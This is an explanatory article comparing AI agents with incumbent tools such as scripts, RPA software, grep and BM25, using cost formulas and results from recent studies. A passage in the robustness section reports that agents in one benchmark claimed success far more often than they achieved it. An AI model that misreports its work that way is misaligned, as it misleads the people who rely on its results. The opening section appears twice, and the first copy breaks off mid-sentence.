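# Comparing AI agents with the simple tools they replace

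## What it means to compare an assistant with an existing tool

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser. An assistant is any language-model system that a person asks for help, including chatbots and agents. Much of the work that people give these systems was already being done by something simpler, such as a keyword search, a calculator, a lookup table, a short program, or an index fund. An agent can do such a job impressively and still do it worse, or at a higher price, than the tool it replaces.

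A clinic may need its patients' mammography reports from a laboratory's web portal that isn't connected to the clinic's own records. It can use a script, a fixed program that logs in, searches for each name and saves the right files. Or it can give an agent the same login and a written instruction, and let the language model choose where to click. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built both for one physician's patients in Brazil. The script is predictable but may break when the laboratory redesigns its pages, while the agent may cope with a redesign but costs more per run.

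Suppose the clinic already runs the script. The script is then the incumbent tool, meaning the non-AI or older method that already does the task and that the agent would replace. It can also serve as a baseline, a reference method whose score helps readers judge other scores. For example, an agent that fetches 90% of reports is less impressive if the script fetches 95%. But if the clinic compared the agent with a script that nobody had repaired since the last redesign, the script would be a weak baseline, meaning a competitor that is outdated, badly tuned or tested under unequal conditions, so beating it would show little. Published research uses weak baselines too. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) points to earlier re-evaluations of recommendation systems, in which carefully set up simple methods matched or beat the deep learning models that were supposed to improve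 on them.

The clinic could also use a hybrid, in which a language model calls or guides the existing tool instead of replacing it. The agent that Schulz and colleagues built is partly a hybrid, since it leaves filtering exams and saving files to fixed code. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, describes another, in which conventional software extracts the text from scanned documents and a language model works on the result. The review rates this approach as cheaper and easier to scale. Hybrids make it somewhat harder to say what counts as an agent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) treat this as a matter of degree, so that a system is more of an agent the less supervision it needs and the more the language model, rather than a fixed program, decides what happens next. When a hybrid does well, its conventional code may be part of the reason.

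### Four yardsticks

People commonly compare an agent with a trivial baseline, a human worker or an earlier AI model, as well as with the existing tool. Each comparison tests something different, and a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the others.

Comparing with the incumbent tool answers the user's question: should I switch? Teams that build agents often skip it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or on trial. Only 39% of those who answered had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, a category that included people doing the job as well as existing software. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Interviews suggested why. Some agents did tasks with no clear predecessor, and others replaced a tangle of human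 procedures, old software and document systems that nobody could easily score as a single competitor. Among practitioners who did evaluate alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. I would not lean on that figure

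## What it means to compare an assistant with an existing tool

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser. An assistant is any language-model system that a person asks for help, including chatbots and agents. Much of the work that people give these systems was already done by something simpler, such as a keyword search, a calculator, a lookup table, a short program or an index fund. An agent can do such a job impressively and still do it worse, or at a higher price, than the tool it replaces.

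For example, a clinic may need its patients' mammography reports from a laboratory's web portal that isn't connected to the clinic's own records. The clinic can use a script, a fixed program that logs in, searches for each name and saves the right files. Or it can give an agent the same login and a written instruction, and let the language model work out where to click. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built both for one physician's patients in Brazil. The script is predictable but may break when the laboratory redesigns its pages. The agent may cope with a redesign, but each run costs more.

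Suppose the clinic already runs the script. The script is then the incumbent tool, the non-AI or older method already in use for a task, which the agent would replace. It can also serve as a baseline, a reference method whose score helps readers judge how good another score is. Fetching nine reports in ten is less impressive if the script fetches nineteen in twenty. But if nobody had repaired the script since the last redesign, it would be a weak baseline, meaning a competitor that is outdated, badly tuned or held to unequal conditions, so that beating it shows little. Weak baselines appear in published research too. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) points to careful re-evaluations of recommendation systems, in which simple methods matched or beat the deep learning models that researchers had proposed.

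The clinic could also use a hybrid, in which a language model calls or guides the existing tool instead of replacing it. The agent that Schulz and colleagues built is already partly a hybrid, since fixed code filters the exams and saves the files. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, describes another, in which conventional software extracts the text from scanned documents and a language model works on the result. The review rates this approach as cheaper and easier to scale. Hybrids make it somewhat unclear what counts as an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it needs less supervision and if the language model, rather than a fixed program, decides more of what happens next. When a hybrid does well, the older code inside it may be partly responsible.

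### Four yardsticks

People compare agents with existing tools, but also with trivial baselines, human workers and earlier AI models. These comparisons test different things, and a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the others.

Comparing an assistant with an existing tool shows someone who has the tool whether to switch. Teams that build agents often skip this comparison. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or on trial. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, which could be existing software or people doing the job. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Interviews suggested that this was because some agents did tasks with no clear predecessor, while others replaced a mix of human procedures,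 old software and document systems that was hard to score as a single baseline. Among practitioners who did evaluate alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. This is weak evidence that agents are usually better, because every respondent already had an agent in use or on trial, and a team whose agent had done worse than a script would probably not have been in the sample.

A trivial baseline is a method with no skill at the task, such as doing nothing or guessing. If the clinic doesn't want two thirds of the exams on the portal, a program that downloads nothing makes the right decision about two thirds of them, so an accuracy of 70% is only slightly better than doing nothing. The trivial baseline shows whether a test measures skill at all. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard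 set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper's checklist for benchmark builders rightly lists trivial agents and non-AI baselines as separate items, because a test can give a do-nothing program a low score and still leave out the tool that people actually use.

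Comparing an AI system with a human worker helps show whether the system could take over that person's work, and at what price. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises this comparison but describes it as the usual one in AI research. Many benchmark reports nevertheless leave it out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. Some researchers also compare prices. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the most accurate models got 82.5% of the tasks right at an average cost of less than $0.25 per task, a fraction of what a participant in a paid online experiment would earn for equivalent work. A cheaper model reached 78% at $0.03. However, a comparison with wages can't show whether an ordinary program would have done the same tasks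 for almost nothing.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one measures progress and helps a team that already uses an agent decide whether to upgrade. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) tracked the lowest expected price of a correct answer from May 2024 to February 2025 and found that it roughly halved every few months for complex quantitative problems. A newer or more expensive model isn't always the better buy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models from 2025 or earlier on the same benchmarks. On a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini tied with GPT-5 at 30% for about a fifth of the cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026) offers a method for this kind of decision, reporting both score and cost when a team tests a changed agent against its current one. These comparisons don't show whether an agent is better than the script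 it would replace, because an agent can double its predecessor's score and still be worse than a program from ten years ago.

Confusing one baseline with another can easily lead to overclaiming, which means saying more about a system's usefulness than the comparison supports. A vendor overclaims if it shows that its new agent beats last year's agent and then tells clinics that the new one will save them money, even if it reports the score honestly.

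### Testing the software or testing the people who use it

A comparison can also test either the software alone or people using it. A system-alone test scores the software's own output. The clinic might run the script and the agent on the same patients and count the correct files. A person-with-tool test scores what people achieve with each tool. The clinic might randomly assign staff to the script or the agent and measure how long they take to complete a patient's record, including time spent noticing and repairing mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between benchmarks, which score a model's outputs on fixed test sets, and trials, which randomise people.

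An agent that does well when tested alone may help very little if its users ask the wrong question or ignore the answer. People may also get a lot of help from a flawed agent if they catch its errors. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) first discusses testing agents alone on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce the computations in published papers. Once the benchmark had stopped being informative, the researchers ran a randomised study in which people reproduced papers with and without an agent. The agent shortened the work and helped people get past obstacles. But the study had only 20 papers and five participants, all of them coauthors of the study who knew when they had the agent. It also had no answer key for checking the reproductions, so it provides much less evidence about correctness than about speed. *UpBench* (2025) describes a more general proposal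 by Haupt and Brynjolfsson, "centaur evaluation", under which humans and AI systems would solve test tasks jointly.

Many person-with-tool tests try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do with an assistant than with the sources they would otherwise use. Organisations use the word inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it in relation to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for gains between model versions, with no people involved.

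Even with the definition fixed, "the sources they would otherwise use" change over time. In safety studies, the comparison group often has ordinary internet access but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now contain AI and that participants can open a chatbot after hours. This makes it harder to measure the effect of AI itself, because the comparison group may be using it too. But a search engine with AI may be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to add a chatbot to the search engine people already have.

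### What the choice is worth

Kapoor and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, separate the researcher's question of what makes a model better from the buyer's question of which system to use, and argue that money belongs in the buyer's. For the clinic, one line of arithmetic covers most of it:

value per task = p·b − (1 − p)·h − c − s/n

Here p is the chance of a correct result, b is its benefit, h is the harm of an error and c is the running cost of one task. The cost of setting up and maintaining the system is s, spread over n tasks.

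Versions of these terms appear in earlier work. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score a model by subtracting its running cost, a price for delay and a price for each error. They suggest pricing an error at more than $100 in medical note-taking and perhaps $1 in searching an online shop. For a wrong medical diagnosis they calculate about $333, from the average malpractice payout and the chance that an error leads to one. That is the cost to the doctor, and it leaves out most of the harm to the patient. The s/n term has a precedent in Kapoor and colleagues, who spent money once on tuning an agent so that each run would cost less, and found that the tuning paid for itself after 1,350 tasks. Erol and colleagues use a simpler measure, dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. This works when someone can recognise a wrong answer and try again, but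 it leaves out the cost of errors that nobody notices.

Suppose a correct report is worth $5 to the clinic and an error costs it $10. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct result (p) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Running cost per task (c) | $0.03 | $0.20 |
| Setup and maintenance (s) | $2,000 | $100 |
| Value per task before setup and maintenance | $4.22 | $3.30 |
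| Value per task at 1,000 tasks | $2.22 | $3.20 |
| Value per task at 10,000 tasks | $4.02 | $3.29 |

The script is more accurate and cheaper to run, but it costs $1,900 more to build and maintain. At 1,000 tasks, the agent is therefore worth $0.98 more per task than the script, while at 10,000 tasks it is worth $0.73 less. Before the $1,900 is counted, the script is worth $0.92 more per task, so it needs about 2,065 tasks to make up the difference. The choice thus depends on the number of tasks and the cost of building and maintaining each tool, as well as on accuracy and running cost. Most of the $0.92 comes from accuracy. The script makes five fewer errors per hundred tasks, and each error costs $15 including the lost benefit, which comes to $0.75 per task. The other $0.17 is running cost, which adds up to $1,700 over 10,000 tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) makes the same point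 about coding agents and a backlog of hundreds of software issues.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer a lot. If the clinic already has its script, the money spent building it can't be recovered, so s should include only future upkeep. If that upkeep is $100, the script is the better choice at any volume. If instead the laboratory keeps redesigning its portal and repairs raise the script's s to $6,000, the break-even point rises to about 6,400 tasks. And if an error costs $100, perhaps because a report lands in the wrong patient's file, the script loses $0.28 per task before setup and the agent loses $5.70. The script is still the better choice of the two, but the clinic shouldn't run either unchecked.

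Zellinger and Thomson conclude that buyers should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors are likely to cost far more than running it. Their experiments compare language models only with one another. By the same reasoning, buyers should choose a script where it makes fewer errors than the best model.

The formula also treats all failures as equally serious, although a missing report that a nurse notices is much less serious than a wrong one that nobody notices. It also assumes that p is known. If staff check every file, p should be the accuracy of the staff and the software together, which only a person-with-tool test can measure, and c should include the staff's time.

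Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether the existing tool is the right baseline for an agent. They differ on how to judge an agent whose work no single tool did before, whether a comparison on one narrow task is a fair test of a system that people value for its range, and how long any such result holds while models and prices keep changing.

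## A script and a browser agent fetching the same medical reports

Robotic process automation is software that does repetitive office work by operating other programs, often through the same screens and buttons a person would use. The clinic's script is an example. Organisations like this kind of automation because, as *ProAgent* (2023) points out, they don't have to rebuild their existing software to use it.

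A script finds each button on a web page through a selector, a short piece of code that identifies an element by its name, label or position. If the laboratory renames a button in the page's code, the selector may match nothing and the script stops, even though the page looks the same to a person. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) cites earlier software research in which most breakages came from changed selectors and rearranged pages rather than from removed features.

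With a browser agent, a program sends the language model the current page at each step, as text or as a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a particular link, and the program carries it out and returns the new page. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes this cycle as a reason-and-act loop, which continues until the model judges the task complete. A renamed button shouldn't matter much to an agent, because its instructions don't include the old name. But the model has to work out the route again for every patient, which costs money each time, and it can make a mistake at any step.

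### One portal, two rounds

Before Schulz and colleagues built their two tools, the physician looked up each patient on the laboratory's portal and downloaded the reports by hand. The researchers wrote a script with Playwright, a programming library for controlling browsers, and built an agent around Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. Both tools had to download mammography and breast ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025 for the same 69 patients, who had 71 relevant exams between them, and skip everything else, including duplicates and pre-operative letters with confusingly similar names. Both repeated the task a week later.

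Both the script and the agent had to work with a portal that had no download button and listed some exams with no information at all. The script opened each candidate report, checked its text for signs that it was a pre-operative letter, and tried up to four ways of saving it as a PDF. The agent navigated the portal on its own but called a fixed tool to check and save each report.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
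|---|---|---|
| Wanted reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Unwanted documents downloaded, out of 314 | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Average time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Accuracy here is the share of correct decisions about whether to download a document. It understates the difference between the tools, because a program that downloaded nothing would have scored 69%. The agent made 16 errors and the script made five.

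All five of the script's errors had the same cause. The portal displays reports inside frames, which are pages within a page, and the script sometimes picked the wrong frame or tried to read one that hadn't finished loading. The researchers found the bug in the logs and fixed it, and it caused no failures in later tests. The published 98.90% includes these errors, so the repaired script would probably score higher. The bug also shows that a script can fail without reporting an error. This one downloaded documents it should have skipped and kept running.

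The agent's errors are harder to explain. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model's reading of the reports was less predictable than the script's fixed text checks, but this doesn't fit easily with their description of the agent, whose download tool ran the same checks. The agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second. The published changes in accuracy and precision imply that it made 12 errors in the first round and four in the second, while the script made three in one round and two in the other. The agent nearly matched the script in its better round, but two rounds are too few to show which was typical. Schulz and colleagues also report that both tools fetched every exam for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five missing reports.

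Speed is the largest difference between the two, but it probably matters least because either could run overnight. At these rates, the agent needs about four hours for the 69 patients and the script needs about 18 minutes.

### What it costs to build and repair a script

The script saves $0.157 per report in running costs. If it costs $1,000 more than the agent to build or repair, it recovers that money after about 6,370 reports, or roughly 90 rounds the size of those in the study. Each round saves about $11, so running cost is a poor reason for a single physician to choose the script. Accuracy is a better reason, because the agent made 11 more errors than the script over 142 wanted reports. If each error takes $10 of staff time to fix, the script saves about $0.93 per report and recovers the $1,000 after about 1,070 reports.

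The $1,000 is only an illustration, because Schulz and colleagues didn't record how long either tool took to build. Besides a written instruction, the agent needed a modified browser library, the purpose-built download tool and the same filtering code as the script. If the two tools cost the same to build and maintain, the script is cheaper from the first report.

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared UiPath, a commercial automation product, with Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 4, and measured building time for each. The tasks were practice exercises from a website for automation developers. One task was to watch a fictional share price and report when it fell below $70. The UiPath version took about 38 minutes to build and the agent's prompt about 10. Another was to copy details from four invoices into a file, which took about 240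 minutes to build in UiPath and 15 with the agent.

UiPath then completed all ten runs of each task. The agent completed nine of ten on the share price and six of ten on the invoices, where it took 203 seconds per run compared with UiPath's 20. With so few runs, neither difference in reliability was statistically significant. The building times are even less certain, because one developer built each automation once. The developer spent about two of the four hours on the invoice task learning text-recognition software and correcting a formatting mistake. Doing the same job by following video tutorials takes about an hour.

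Each invoice run cost about $0.28 with the agent. At $50 an hour, the extra 225 minutes a developer spends writing the script cost about $188. If the script costs almost nothing to run, it recovers that amount after about 670 runs. If the developer needed only an hour to write it, it would recover the difference after about 135 runs. Průcha and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could suit small automations that don't run often. But the agent would need to become more reliable first, because someone has to redo the four runs in ten that fail.

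A developer builds a script once but has to repair it whenever a change to the website breaks it. At the prices in the Brazilian study, an hour's repair at $50 cancels the savings on about 320 reports. A clinic that fetched 71 reports between redesigns would therefore lose money by using the script, before counting errors, if the agent needed no repairs. For a hospital that fetched thousands, the repair would cancel only a small part of the savings.

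*Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) estimates that a script framework requires $200 to $600 of engineering time a month, while a browser agent requires $1,350 to $2,160 in model fees and up to $100 of engineering time. The estimates come from the framework's developer and concern testing websites rather than fetching records. The framework repairs many of its own selectors, which keeps maintenance costs low. In one demonstration with a deliberately outdated selector, it found the right element in under a second by trying other ways to identify it, without using a language model.

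### Redesigned pages and stronger models

The main argument for agents is that they keep working when a page changes. The Brazilian study hardly tested this because, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, the portal's layout stayed the same throughout. They also tested only one portal and one model.

Průcha and colleagues came closer with a third task, copying spreadsheet data into a web form that rearranges its fields every round. The agent kept finding the right fields, but its software froze before it could finish, so the researchers recorded only one run and counted it as a failure. UiPath passed all ten of its runs. A script can thus handle a moving layout if its developer knows about the movement in advance, but an unexpected redesign is a harder test.

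Chen and colleagues tested changes of this kind by setting 355 tasks on copies of three web systems, then altering the pages while keeping every task possible. The agents could reuse procedures learned on the original sites, and ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of them among the strongest models of 2026. They completed 41% of tasks on the unaltered pages, 35% when the layout and the code that identifies elements changed, and 19% when pop-ups blocked the page. The sort of change that typically breaks scripts therefore reduced the agents' success rate fairly little, while pop-ups, which a person would simply close, more than halved it.

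*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs from different periods of the web. People completed 97% of the tasks. Small open models completed far fewer, but the scores of most that read the page's code varied by only about six percentage points between designs. One model that worked from annotated screenshots ranged from 3% to 21%. Training on a single design could make an agent worse on others. A model trained only on the oldest design scored 23% on it, but its score on a modern design fell from 19% to 10%.

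Neither benchmark ran a script on the altered pages, so we can't tell whether a script would have lost more than the agents did. It might well have, since a script with a broken selector usually can't continue until someone repairs it. In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), an agent recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script. But agents can also fail without anyone noticing. In *WebPageBench* (2026), agents reported success far more often than they achieved it, according to the website's logs, so a clinic would still need to check the files.

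A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes than the one in Brazil. In *GPA*, Zhao, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model at the time, against their own tool, which records a person doing a task once and then replays it. On 16 desktop tasks, such as booking flights and entering job candidates' details, the replay tool always succeeded and took 34 seconds on average. Gemini succeeded 89% of the time and took 329 seconds. On the longer tasks, which averaged 27 steps, it succeeded 88% of the time. If errors at each step are independent, it got about 99.5% of steps right, so a model that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail one long task in eight.

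This was a small pilot run by the tool's makers, and it didn't include redesigned pages. The tool is also less likely to break than an ordinary script, because it recognises buttons by their appearance and surroundings. But it is still a replay tool and can't work out how to pick a different date on a calendar.

Stronger models are also likely to cost more than $0.187 per report. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) cites community benchmarks in which frontier models cost $1.00 to $3.20 per routine task. At $1 per report, the script would recover an extra $1,000 after about 1,030 reports instead of 6,370.

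### Letting a model write the script

Language models can also write scripts, which may be a better use for them when a task repeats. Chundru proposes calling a model once to write the workflow and again only when something breaks. Chundru estimates that repeating a five-step job 500 times would cost $150 in model fees with an ordinary agent, $15 with an agent that reuses much of its earlier work, and less than $0.10 with a workflow written once. Models produced a usable workflow in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings and 8 of 10 at filling in forms, and a person could patch the failures. Chundru works for an automation vendor, and nobody ran the ordinary agent to check the $150 estimate.

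In *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent does the task several times, and the system then turns its actions into a script. If the script fails during checking, the agent takes over and the system uses what happened to improve the code. On later similar tasks, the scripts used 82% to 96% fewer tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, 2026) describes a method that also has a model write the script, but records which code performs each step, so that a repair replaces only the code from the failure onwards.

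If these methods work on a portal like the laboratory's, much of the $1,000 would be saved, because a model would do most of the building and repairing that a developer used to do. A browser agent would then make sense mainly for jobs that run a few times, or that vary too much between runs for anyone to write the steps down.

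## Keyword search against embeddings and search agents in document collections

The clinic's script could find each report because it had the patient's name. People who search a large collection of documents often don't know which words the right passage contains, which is the main reason to replace keyword search with a method that works on meaning. Several papers from 2026 tested the replacements. In most of them, an AI agent uses keyword search in place of a newer search method, although the titles suggest a contest between an old tool and AI.

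### How each method works

The simplest method is exact matching. Grep, a program from the 1970s that comes with most Unix-like systems, reads files and prints every line that contains a given string of characters. It needs no preparation, but it doesn't rank what it finds, so a common word can return thousands of lines in no useful order.

BM25 is a formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. The search engine first builds an index of which documents contain each word and how often. It then gives each document a score by adding up, over the words in the query:

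IDF · f·(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁·(1 − b + b·L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that appears in ten of them has a weight of 6.86, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.69.

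The two settings, k₁ and b, control how much repetition counts and how much the formula penalises long documents. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the common values of k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. In a document of average length, L/A is 1 and the bracket after k₁ is also 1. Leaving IDF aside, one occurrence then scores 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2) = 1, and three occurrences score 3 × 2.2 / (3 + 1.2) = 1.57. Ten score 1.96, and no number of occurrences can reach 2.2. In a document twice the average length, three occurrences score only 1.29, because long documents tend to repeat words anyway.

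Embedding search matches a query to text by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system cuts the documents into chunks and stores an embedding of each chunk in a vector index. It then computes the query's embedding and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

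Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a language model that writes an answer. In the standard version, the program searches once, usually with embeddings, and puts the best few chunks into the model's prompt along with the question. If the search misses the right passage, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

A search agent can search repeatedly, reading the results each time and then rephrasing the query, opening a document or answering. It can use grep, BM25, embeddings or a mix. The choice between keywords and embeddings is therefore separate from the choice between one search and many, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which change mattered.

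### When the words don't match

Keyword search fails when the right document uses different words from the query. A keyword search for "heart attack" will miss a report that says only "myocardial infarction", but an embedding search should find it. Tuning BM25 won't help, because neither query word appears in the report.

Misleading words in a query can harm keyword search as much as missing ones. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well each method finds the source files that a described software change affects in *Embeddings vs. Grep*. One change concerned pandas, a data-analysis library. When the description stated the behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 keyword search ranked the right file first and the embedding search ranked it seventh. With the developer's original title, which included "DOC" and "docs", BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth,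 while the embedding search ranked the right file first.

Even a difference in punctuation can make a keyword search fail. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) searched a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. A plain grep for 48964.89 finds nothing because the report prints the number as 48,964.89.

The same report shows where embeddings work poorly. About 87% of its lines are table rows, and thousands of similar numbers in similar rows have similar embeddings. A number's unit, which may be lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), is usually in a header about 13 lines above it. A chunk can therefore contain the right number without its unit, and the model's answer can then be wrong by a factor of 100. Tamang and colleagues wrote software that copies the unit into each chunk, which nearly eliminated this problem. But about 28% of the chunks with numbers still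 didn't show which year they referred to.

An agent can sometimes fix a mismatch between a query and the documents by itself. In Turnbull's *search apis replaced by agents* (2026), an agent searched a shop's catalogue for "pvc coupler" and got connectors for network cables. It worked out that the shopper probably wanted plumbing parts and tried "PVC pipe coupler". This only works if the model can guess which words the document is likely to contain.

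### Four ways to search one report

In August 2026, Tamang and colleagues tested both design choices on the Gujarat report with 51 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote every answer.

| Accuracy and cost per question | One search | Agent searching repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | BM25: 51.0%, $0.020 | Plain grep: 66.7%, $0.043 |
| Embeddings | 15.7%, $0.023 | 27.5%, $0.050 |

A language model reading BM25's search results answered nearly twice as many questions as the agent with embedding search (the paper's "agentic RAG"), at 40% of the cost. Here a simple search tool beat an agent. The 66.7% result is not such a case, because an agent chose what to search for with grep and which lines to read.

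The researchers' own system, READ, is the same agent with a version of grep that ignores some formatting, such as commas in numbers. It answered 58.8% of the questions, four questions fewer than the agent with plain grep, a difference too small to mean much. READ did better than BM25 on 13 questions and worse on 9. If each of those 22 questions were decided by a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. READ also cost 2.9 times as much as BM25, and Tamang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone choosing a system on accuracy and cost should seriously consider BM25.

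The embedding scores probably make embeddings look worse than they are. Retrieving 16 chunks instead of eight raised the single embedding search's accuracy from 15.7% to 35.3%. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves. Their first 25 produced no significant differences between systems, so they added questions on parts of the report they had neglected, knowing that embedding search is weak there. As the set grew, the single embedding search's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 15.7%. The researchers disclose all of this, but the result holds for one document full of tables and may not hold for ordinary prose.

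### Keyword search in an agent's hands

*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, February 2026) compared an agent that could run repeated keyword searches on PDF files with a RAG system that made one embedding search and received up to five chunks. The two systems therefore differed both in search method and in whether they could search repeatedly. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024.

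On five sets of essays and technical documents, the keyword agent's answers averaged 91% of the RAG system's score. The two almost tied on documents about the Solana blockchain, but the agent reached only 80% of the RAG system's score on Paul Graham's essays. The agent did better than RAG on company filings, averaging 33% in the paper's results table (30% in its text) against 24%. The agent's somewhat lower scores on prose, even with extra searches, and higher scores on financial documents fit the Gujarat result. The agent's practical advantage is that nobody has to build and update a vector index.

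*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, May 2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the agent the same and changing only its search tool. It used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks about details in long chat histories. It tested five models in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and pass it its search results.

When the search results went straight to the model, grep beat embeddings in all ten combinations of model and harness. With Claude Opus 4.6, grep scored 93.1% and embeddings scored 83.6% in Chronos, the researchers' own harness. In Anthropic's Claude Code, grep scored 76.7% and embeddings scored 75.0%, a difference of two questions. When the results went to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings won in five of the ten combinations.

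The ten wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Chronos gives the agent the top 15 results of an embedding search at the start of each question, so its grep runs apparently weren't purely grep. The paper's second experiment, which varied the amount of irrelevant conversation, also disagrees with the first. With the full chat histories, embeddings led for three of the five models in Chronos, and Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 94.0%, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment. If the conditions were the same, as their descriptions suggest, the results differ more between experiments than between most pairs of search tools.

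The choice of search tool may also matter less with stronger models, which can probably supply the synonyms that keyword search lacks. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) tested a different memory system on LongMemEval with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The system scored 94.0% with embeddings, 93.6% with grep, 93.4% with BM25 and 95.2% with keywords and embeddings together. Xue and colleagues similarly found that changing a coding agent's search tool moved the share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files by only about four percentage points, while changing the model and its setup moved that share from 3% to 30% on a smaller set of tasks.

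But keyword search can also do well when an agent rarely retries a search. In *SAGE* (2026), a research agent that made only 1.1 to 1.2 searches per question did much better on short-answer questions with BM25 than with embedding-based alternatives.

### Larger collections and better settings

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fuller set of command-line tools. Their method, direct corpus interaction, lets an agent search the files for one word, filter the results by another and read a few lines around each match. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with 830 difficult research questions and about 100,000 documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly for $1,016 in total with these tools, and 69.0% for $1,440 with embedding search.

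The two agents also ran in different harnesses, so the search tools may not explain the whole difference. The command-line agent's advantage seems to have come largely from close reading. The embedding agent had found at least one of the right documents for 142 of the 176 questions that only the command-line agent got right. The same paper reports a much larger lead on questions that require several steps, 83.0% compared with 52.3%, but there the competing agents ran on far smaller models, so they are a weak baseline.

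On 100 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions in this paper, agents running the small GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with embeddings, and 61% with just grep and a file-reading tool. BM25's low score may be partly due to poor settings. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* that their software's default settings suit short passages, while documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 5,000 words. They raised b from 0.4 to 1 and k₁ from 0.9 to 25. With the higher k₁, three occurrences of a search term in an average-length document count 2.79 times as much as one, up from 1.46 times. On a sample of 100 questions, these changes alone raised the score of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 64% to 82%.

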